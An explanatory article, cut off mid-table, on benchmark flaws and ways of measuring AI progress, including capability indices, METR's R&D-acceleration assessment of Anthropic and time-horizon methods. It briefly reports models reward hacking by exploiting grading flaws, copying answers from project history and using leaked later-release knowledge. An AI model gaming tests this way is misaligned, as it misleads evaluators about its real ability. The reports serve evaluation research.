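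OpenAI audited 138 tasks from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them could score at most about 84 percent.

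Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. The tasks and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the problem and its fix, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on at least one of them its reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the software.

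Flawed tests lower the scores, and leaked answers raise them. An outsider cannot tell from a score of 80.9 percent alone how large either effect is, so the ceiling of 84 percent is also uncertain.

### The successors

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The odds of success increased more than 13-fold, doubling about every two months. On SWE-bench Verified, which is supposed to measure the same skill, the odds had been doubling once a year.

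*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong the day after OpenAI recommended the new test, and a commenter there who had audited the whole benchmark judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. In July 2026 OpenAI finished its own audit, estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The best models had passed 80 percent of the tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. Some tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that some models had copied the answer from the project's own history.

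In June 2026, the coding company Cognition published *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a benchmark that grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change, considering style and scope as well as correctness. It reports results for three sets of tasks, each contained in the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on all three, and Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model.

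| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 | Ratio of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hardest | 13.4% | 3.8% | 3.5 |
| 100 hardest | 34.3% | 16% | 2.1 |
| All 150 | 51.8% | 37% | 1.4 |

Someone who wanted to know how many times better Opus was than Kimi could get any of these three ratios from the same benchmark.

### Why a new benchmark breaks the trend

Each replacement benchmark starts a new series of scores, and there is no fixed way to convert them to the old scale. In early 2025, researchers including the lead author of MMLU introduced a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, on which the best model scored 13.4 percent. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent on MMLU the same year. Lee points out that the new test is clearly harder, but that it is difficult to say by how much.

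An index that averages several benchmarks can still jump when one of them is replaced. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test in its index of coding agents. That change alone raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex tool, from 65 to 76 and moved it ahead of a rival from Anthropic.

Scores from different dates may not be comparable even when the questions stay the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", records a major upgrade in February 2026 to the tools, software environment and limits that models work with. When Epoch AI retested key models, their scores improved significantly, and its default chart now leaves out the earlier results. FrontierCode has also changed its rules. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised version gives a zero to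 any run that made unfair use of the internet.

Transistor counts do not have these problems. Engineers can compare a chip from 1975 with one from 2024 because the unit is the same, and the count has no maximum, so they never have to replace it with a harder test.

### How reliable is reliable enough?

Apparent progress also depends on how consistently a model must succeed. If a model's success rate on a single try at a task rises from 90 to 99 percent, it has improved by a tenth. If each try is independent, its chance of succeeding 16 times in a row rises from about 19 to 85 percent (0.9^16 to 0.99^16), more than a fourfold improvement. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 16 tries barely changes, because it was already practically certain to do so.

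*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), tests models on questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related ones, and each question was run six times. The researchers used the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 86 percent by the stricter standard.

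| Older and newer model | At least one of 16 correct | Single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% to 100% | 96.8% to 97.8% | 83.4% to 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 100% to 100% | 85.7% to 93.4% | 49.7% to 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% to 100% | 83.8% to 87.1% | 44.7% to 56.8% |

Between OpenAI's two Astra models, the score rose by zero, one or nine points, depending on the scoring standard. The gains still differ when the scores are converted to odds. The odds of a correct answer on a single try rose 1.5-fold, and the odds of 16 correct answers rose 2.4-fold.

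The ordinary score also doesn't determine the strict score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right about 70 percent of the time. It actually does so 92 percent of the time, because most of its errors are on a few questions that it misses on nearly every try. Across all 18 models in the study, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes.

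Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the 86 percent does not estimate how reliable these models are in everyday use. There is no equivalent figure for people, because human raters saw only one question from each group and had one attempt at it. They answered 80.3 percent of the 315 candidate questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then dropped flawed questions and those that fewer than three of four raters solved. On the remaining 136, the raters had answered 90.8 percent correctly.

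### From the score to what people care about

Lewis argues that a better test would not be enough, because judging ability from a score requires two separate inferences. The first is from the score to the trait the test measures, such as skill at answering mathematics questions. The second is from that trait to what people care about, such as being good at mathematics.

If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics. This holds even if both inferences are rather loose, because ranking the students requires only a positive correlation at each step. The scores do not show that the first student is 50 percent better, which would require a nearly exact relationship at both steps.

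A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 meters is about half as fast as a professional sprinter, since the time gives the speed and speed is what "fast" means. A stopwatch measures a football player's speed just as well, but a player who runs 10 percent faster is not 10 percent better at football. Ball control is harder to measure, because nobody knows whether equal differences in scores on a skills test reflect equal differences in skill. Lewis makes the same objection to Epoch AI's capability index and METR's time horizons.

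### When doubled odds are real

The most promising way to give ability a true zero comes from games. Elo ratings have none, but they derive from a model that does, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry. It gives each player a strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

Doubling a player's strength doubles the player's odds of beating any opponent, and a player of zero strength always loses. An Elo rating is a logarithm of this strength, so each doubling adds about 120 points.

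The same formula works for tests if each question counts as an opponent. A model that answers half the questions correctly is as strong as the test, and one that answers two-thirds correctly is twice as strong as the test. The odds in the invented series then measure strength, which doubles every year.

Suppose a model's odds of answering a question correctly equal its strength divided by the question's difficulty. Doubling its strength then doubles the odds calculated from its overall score only if all the questions are equally hard. If half the questions have a difficulty of one tenth of the model's strength and the other half have a difficulty of ten times its strength, the model scores 50 percent. Doubling its strength raises the score to 56 percent, compared with 66.7 percent if all the questions were equally hard, because the model already gets most of the easy questions right and still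 fails most of the hard ones. The odds calculated from the overall score rise by only 27 percent.

Even with equally hard questions, the doubling is in the odds of winning, not in skill. Lewis says that a model that beats another in 99.9 percent of programming contests is not therefore a thousand times better at programming. The best chess programs would never lose to a person, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win so reliably partly because they don't make the obvious mistakes that people make.

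The odds also depend on the kind of contest. If Alice wins two-thirds of her games against Bob, her odds are 2 to 1. In a best-of-three match she wins 74 percent of the time, so her odds are almost 2.9 to 1, although neither player has improved. Lewis gives an example from hiring, in which Alice is 10 percent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences as small as 1 percent will nearly always choose Alice, while one who notices only differences of 50 percent or more will choose almost at random.

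### The case for narrower measures

One reader replied on the forum where Lewis's essay appeared that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with Lewis. That may be so, but executives have still told investors that capabilities double every six months.

Another reader objected that temperature, the usual example of a well-measured quantity, was not simple either, because two kinds of thermometer that agree at 0 and 100 degrees can disagree in between. Lewis accepts the comparison and hopes that a theory of AI ability will eventually do what physics did for temperature. But the liquids in thermometers all expand almost linearly with temperature, so early scientists had only small discrepancies to explain. Measures of AI differ much more, since some rise linearly and others exponentially.

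A reader of Vaintrob's post argued that if scores have followed a straight line on some scale so far, the line may predict next year's score even if the scale has no natural unit. This is a reasonable defense of forecasting, but a predicted score still doesn't show how many times better a model will be. Another reader pointed out that society already uses test results to sort people into jobs, and suggested reporting what percentage of people a model outperforms at a task that matters. This percentage is easy to understand, but it gives only a ranking, so moving from the 50th to the 60th percentile need not be the same improvement as moving from the 89th to the 99th.

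Vaintrob and Lewis both recommend asking more specific questions. Vaintrob prefers quantities with their own units, such as how much faster people finish a job with AI or how much profit an AI agent makes. To show how far models have come, Vaintrob would put samples of their work side by side, or record when a model first does something no earlier model could. Lewis suggests that someone worried about AI and computer security look at the number of attacks, the price of insurance against them and the number of known software flaws. For AI as a whole, Lewis considers economic measures the least bad, because they at least measure what an improvement is worth to someone.

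A narrow measure covers less, and Vaintrob admits that it is hard to know what superhuman play at Go implies about the risks of AI. Vaintrob still prefers a measure that is reliable within a small area to a general one whose units nobody can interpret.

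## Combining many benchmarks into one capability index

Benchmarks become saturated, and each replacement starts a new series of scores. Epoch AI deals with this by combining results from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, more than twice as fast as before. The ECI has no true zero, so it cannot be used to measure doublings in capability. The faster rise in scores is evidence that progress has sped up only if equal numbers of points represent equal gains.

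### Item response theory

Schools often need to compare students who took different exams. A score of 60 percent on a hard exam may reflect more ability than 80 percent on an easy one, but nobody knows in advance how hard each exam is. Statisticians developed item response theory to estimate the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to AI, with models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions:

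score = σ(discrimination × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. The logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 1.5 and a discrimination of 2. A model with a capability of 1 scores σ(2 × −0.5), or 27 percent, and a model with a capability of 2 scores σ(2 × 0.5), or 73 percent.

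Researchers know only the scores, so they have to estimate the models' capabilities from them. The log-odds of the two scores are −1 and 1, a difference of 2. Dividing by the discrimination, which is also 2, gives a capability gap of 1 unit. If the discrimination were 4, the same scores would give a gap of only half a unit, so any error in the estimated discrimination causes an error in the estimated capabilities.

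Elo ratings use the same curve, but with the same discrimination for every opponent, so a chess rating can be converted into a playing strength with a true zero. Lewis points out that this conversion fails when discriminations differ. One more unit of capability multiplies a model's odds of success by 2.7 on a benchmark with a discrimination of 1 and by 7.4 on one with a discrimination of 2, so no single factor describes how much stronger the model became.

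### Joining the benchmarks

The method can compare models that never took the same test if other models link them. For example, if two benchmarks each have a discrimination of 1 and only model B took both, B's scores link the models that took only the first benchmark to those that took only the second.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
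| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | – | 73% | 4 |

If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0, Model A's capability is also 0, because it scored 50 percent there. Model B's log-odds on the same benchmark are 2, so its capability is 2. On the hard benchmark, B's log-odds are −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model C's capability is one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, which are 98 percent for C on the easy benchmark and 5 percent for A on the hard one.

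Ho and colleagues called this "stitching" and named their paper after the Rosetta Stone, which let scholars translate between scripts. In real data the discriminations are also unknown, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and discriminations that best reproduce all the scores. The calculation doesn't use when a model came out or how much compute it took, yet the estimated capabilities of the best models rose in a nearly straight line over time.

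The ECI's data are sparse compared with data from tests of people. According to Lewis, the index covers about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, and a typical model has results on fewer than half of the benchmarks. A test of human ability may have hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people. Ho acknowledges that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the original research and collaborated on it.

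### Why the index cannot double

Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the formula predicts the same scores. Multiplying all the capabilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the discriminations by 10 also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. The test results therefore cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, so Epoch AI chose them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Its *FAQ* says that absolute values are meaningless by themselves.

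Ho and colleagues used an older scale, on which GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, 27 percent more. On the ECI, the same models score 137.6 and 150, a difference of 9 percent. If progress continued at about 0.55 points a year on the older scale, the best score would be double GPT-5's in under five years. On the ECI, at 14 points a year, doubling would take almost eleven years. Neither doubling time is meaningful, because it depends on the choice of scale.

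Rates of progress can still be compared, because the ratio of one year's gain to another's does not depend on the scale's zero or unit. The comparison is meaningful only if a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures task length. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year would double the time horizon, though not the ECI itself, about every 4.3 months.

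### The trend since 2024

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to reasoning models and another to non-reasoning models, using only models that set a record when they came out. The line for the ten non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rises about 6 points a year, while the line for the 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, rises 14. In September 2024 the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

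| Model | Release | ECI | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed by definition |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The trend line for reasoning models had projected about 168 for that date, with a 90 percent interval from 164 to 174. The record is about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the interval. One such result may be chance, and several more are needed to show whether the trend has become steeper again.

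Small differences on the ECI mean little, because Epoch AI recalculates every score when new results come in. In an earlier version, Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. In the September 2026 version, GPT-5.2 is ahead by 153.3 to 153.1.

Epoch AI first reported the change of pace in an analysis of models released up to December 2025. It found that the best score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon, measured on a logarithmic scale, began growing 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI's more thorough follow-up, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve, from a single straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated the test.

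Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. There was a jump between the two lines, and the slope for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other curves that bend upward predicted nearly as well, so the study supports an acceleration but does not determine the rate. It also does not isolate the cause, because reasoning models arrived at about the same time as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer.

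### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025 at one company, Anthropic. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5, after spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The assessment's central measurement comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index.

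Anthropic built its index by adapting Epoch AI's published code and adding hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to public ones, so scores on the two indices are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, scores 179.4 on Anthropic's index and 174 on Epoch AI's.

EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) give METR's main figures. All of these figures compare the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

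| Estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 also plausible |

METR's overall judgment covers well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR cautioned that progress on broader, less well-defined work may be different. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) omits the limit to well-specified tasks when it reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

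METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also warned that its estimate could be too high if Anthropic's recent models were overfitted to the benchmarks, meaning they did better on those tests than on similar work.

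Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup, and thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves about how much AI had contributed.

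Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has one index, built mostly from private benchmarks, and the judgment of researchers who saw more of the evidence. That judgment is more credible because METR took no payment from Anthropic, but outsiders still cannot reproduce it.

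If AI did double the pace, it must have sped up research by far more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this is because progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods, and AI has sped up only the methods. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better methods raise efficiency sixfold. Doubling the combined pace without extra growth in compute requires methods to improve 2.9 times as fast, close to Cotra's own estimate of 2.5 to 3. Researchers also need compute for experiments. In a simple model where experiments and labor matter equally, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labor. Cotra raises this to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, but says the figure is very uncertain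 because it depends on both the simple model and METR's estimate.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's scores can also be read as a single large step that would not make later progress faster. The company had introduced Mythos, a new family of larger models above its existing Opus family. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend on the company's index, while Claude Opus 4.7, released later, scored only 1 point above it.

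Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the public models alone could support that reading, but that the unreleased models in METR's graph rule it out. Adding them raised the estimated speedup to 1.9, from about 1.7 in a document Anthropic had published with an earlier model.

The forum user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump followed by faster growth fits quite well. With Sonnet models (a smaller family) left out, the scores jump when Mythos arrives and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the faster growth ten weeks later, to give Anthropic's researchers time to learn to use the new model, raises the figure to 1.69. Part of METR's figure of 1.9 would then come from the jump.

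This is an informal reanalysis of a published graph, and dprkay doubts parts of it. Taken separately, the Opus models have recently gained almost 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for Mythos. The two rates cannot both last, because the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suspects that Anthropic is training Opus on the outputs of Mythos, which would let Opus catch up for a while. The error bars are also wide enough that the pattern could be noise. On balance, dprkay accepts that the pace is now about twice what it was, but thinks it was closer to 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026.

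Another explanation is based on timing. nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread with later additions, that the 2024 acceleration happened mainly at OpenAI, whose models then dominated the frontier. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Each company may therefore have had one speedup, from training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credits the 2024 acceleration to help from AI agents, which were not good enough at the time.

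Epoch AI's public scores show the same change at Anthropic. The company's top score rose 20.4 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about 13 a year, and 27 points in the next 13.3 months, to Claude Fable 5.2, or about 24 a year. The second rate is 1.9 times the first. This calculation uses only the first and last model of each period, so the close match with METR's figure is partly luck. But it suggests that the speedup is not an artifact of Anthropic's private benchmarks. It doesn't show whether AI caused the speedup.

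### How the assumed curve sets the intervals

Lewis's main criticism of the ECI is that its equal steps come from the logistic curve, which Epoch AI chose by convention. Statisticians also use a curve derived from the normal distribution for tests. The two curves look almost the same, and scores alone rarely show which is right, but they give different distances between scores. The distance from 50 to 99 percent is 4.6 times the distance from 50 to 73 percent on the logistic curve, but 3.8 times on the normal one.

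By itself, this is a small problem. Lewis found that replacing each model's ECI with its rank gives a similar picture, with a correlation of about 0.97, so no sensible change of curve will reverse the overall trend. The larger assumption is that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, only shifted or stretched. If the shapes differ, the scores can still rank the models, but the distances between models could be almost anything.

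Lewis compares the ECI with IQ, whose designers set the average at 100 and fit the scores to a bell curve. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by definition, but nobody can check whether the two steps represent the same increase in intelligence.

### Sharper benchmarks

A more specific concern is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have on average about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. The same gain in capability raises scores more on a benchmark with higher discrimination.

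The formula corrects for this by dividing by the discrimination, which works only if the discrimination is estimated correctly. Epoch AI's procedure lowers the estimated discriminations to prevent extreme values when data are scarce. When Lewis turned this off, the ratio of the newer benchmarks' discrimination to the older ones' rose from 1.5 to about 2. If 2 is correct, Epoch AI's procedure would make every gain on the newer benchmarks look a third larger than it was (2 / 1.5), and steady progress would appear to accelerate.

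That is much less than the change Epoch AI reports, from 6 to 14 points a year. Errors in discrimination would therefore explain only part of the acceleration, unless they are much larger than Lewis's figures suggest.

The newer benchmarks also test different skills. Many cover mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which reasoning models do best, so adding them shifts the index toward the strengths of the newest models. A model that improved only in mathematics would gain more points on an index with many mathematics tests than on one with few. Lewis considers the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

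### Epoch AI's cross-checks

In the April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for the same acceleration in three other measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics index built from individual questions, and WeirdML, a coding test in which models have five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The time horizon and the mathematics index also accelerated, but WeirdML did not; a single straight line fitted it best.

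Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster when each new record counts as a data point. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with a value for every day, drawing a straight line between one record and the next, and its main conclusions held.

They deal less well with the change in benchmarks. Only one of the tests in the mathematics index is older than 2024, and Lewis estimates that its discrimination is 30 to 40 percent lower than that of the newer tests. METR's set of tasks may have a similar break between short and long tasks. If both measures became more discriminating at the same time as the ECI, they could share its distortion, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

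WeirdML, a single test that stayed the same throughout, is the only measure that shows no acceleration, as Lewis's explanation would predict. Epoch AI's explanation is that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks like WeirdML's, which allow few attempts and no tools. Both explanations fit the result, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of slope reliably.

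The best evidence would come from a benchmark easy enough to distinguish between the models of 2022 but hard enough to test those of 2026. Epoch AI says the shortage of such benchmarks is the main limitation of its study. It also notes that the three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in these areas has likely accelerated, but the acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to grade.

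### An index that can double

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) takes a different approach from the ECI, constructing its Aggregate State of the Art index (ASOTA) the way financial firms construct a stock-market index. ASOTA covers 8,858 combinations of a task and a dataset, such as translating a standard set of English sentences into German. The index rises when a new model improves on the record for one of these combinations, with more weight for those that many researchers have worked on. It also rises when researchers introduce a new combination, so it can keep growing after older tests are saturated.

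The ASOTA index doubled about every two and a half to three years, more slowly than Moore's law. Computer chess improved at a similar pace. This fits the Elo record, in which ratings rose 38 points a year. At 120 points per doubling of playing strength, that is a doubling about every three years. The number of papers and patents on AI doubled only every ten years over a longer period.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Multiple in ten years |
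|---|---|---|
| Components on a chip, Moore's law | 2 years | 32 |
| ASOTA index | 2.5 to 3 years | 10 to 16 |
| AI papers and patents | 10 years | 2 |

Douglas and Verstyuk explain the slower growth with a standard formula from economics:

output = productivity × computing power^0.2 × researchers^0.8

In this formula, the exponent for labor should equal the share of income that goes to wages, which is about 80 percent in research organizations. The exponents therefore do not come from fitting the AI data. Computing power has an exponent of 0.2, so it must double five times for output to double once. If it doubles every two years, as under Moore's law, output doubles every ten, which matches the data on papers and patents. The faster growth of ASOTA could reflect the larger share of the world's computing that has gone into AI. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every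 six months after 2010, and at that rate the formula has output doubling every two and a half years.

The formula is simple and the evidence is limited, with only 14 yearly values for ASOTA. The paper is also from January 2025, too early to capture much of the progress of reasoning models.

The ASOTA index combines better results with a growing number of tests. Researchers can therefore raise it by publishing new benchmarks even if no model has improved, so its doubling time is not a rate of growth in ability either.

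## How task time horizons are measured

METR measures a model's time horizon by how long skilled people need for the tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. This gives the measure a natural unit, time, which the Epoch Capabilities Index lacks. In 2019, the best models could finish only tasks that take a person less than a minute. The horizon reached about an hour by early 2025 and about a working week by November 2026.

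### Choosing the tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the time horizon measure using 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a software developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
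| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Open-ended research engineering in machine learning |

One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and the right answer is the one named "run.sh". A one-minute task is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

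METR wrote the short SWAA tasks to measure older models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task in the other two collections, all of which take a person about a minute or more. The researchers wrote the SWAA tasks before they saw any model attempt them, so the results could not influence the choice of questions.

Most HCAST tasks resemble work that someone might pay for, and METR did not select them for being hard for AI. A computer grades every task. At least one person has completed each one, which rules out impossible tasks like the ones OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them.

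A long task also has to be a single piece of work. On its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one and finish in an hour. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

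### Timing people

METR's human completion times for HCAST come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the models, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, such as using AI tools. They earned a bonus for completing a task and another for doing it faster than other people.

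A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits a scale on which each doubling counts as an equal step, and one very slow person affects it less than the ordinary average.

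METR timed the other two collections differently. Its own employees did the SWAA tasks on a web page that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. For RE-Bench, people had about eight hours to get the best result they could, so METR counts each task as eight hours long. The pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

The study drew on more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or about half. The researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks because nobody had completed them under the proper conditions.

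Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. If someone works for six hours and gives up, the attempt doesn't affect the task's estimated length, even though it suggests that the task is long. ErnestScribbler (2026), a forum user who reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting failed attempts makes the models' time horizons 28 to 47 percent longer. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

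The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the reanalysis. If every task takes 40 percent longer than METR estimates, every model's horizon is also 40 percent longer, and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate could be wrong, however, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. Those tasks would then look too short compared with the easier ones, and the trend would look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

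Task length also depends on how well people know the code. On a few real problems in METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Three AI models' success rates on five of these problems were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

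### Running the models

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR connects it to a scaffold, a program that lets the model run commands on a computer and read the results. The team first adjusts this setup on a small separate set of tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in the full set, with limits on time and tokens. The original study used about eight runs per task.

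METR counts each run as a success or a failure. If a task produces a score, such as how far a model reduced a loss, METR sets a threshold based on human performance, and a model that gets most of the way to the threshold still fails. This affects the hardest tasks most, because models often make some progress on them.

Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review suspicious runs and correct the scores. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens to finish. According to METR, all of this takes at least one or two weeks per model, and METR does not measure every notable release.

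Some tasks are closely related, such as making a 3-by-3 crossword and a 5-by-5 one. A model that can do the first can often do the second, so METR gives less weight to tasks from large families. Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four crossword tasks therefore counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

### From successes to a horizon

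A model succeeds less often as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to this decline. With h for the model's 50 percent horizon and t for the human time a task takes, the formula is:

log-odds of success = slope × (log h − log t)

This is the formula used in item response theory, except that METR bases a task's difficulty on the time people needed instead of estimating it from the models' scores. In the original data, the logarithm of human time explained about 83 percent of the variation in how often models succeeded at different tasks.

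Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by 0.6:

log-odds of success = 0.6 × (log2 120 − log2 t)

A 30-minute task is two halvings shorter than the two-hour horizon, so the log-odds are 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, and the chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77 percent. An eight-hour task is two doublings longer, so the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance of success is 23 percent.

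| Length of task | Log-odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
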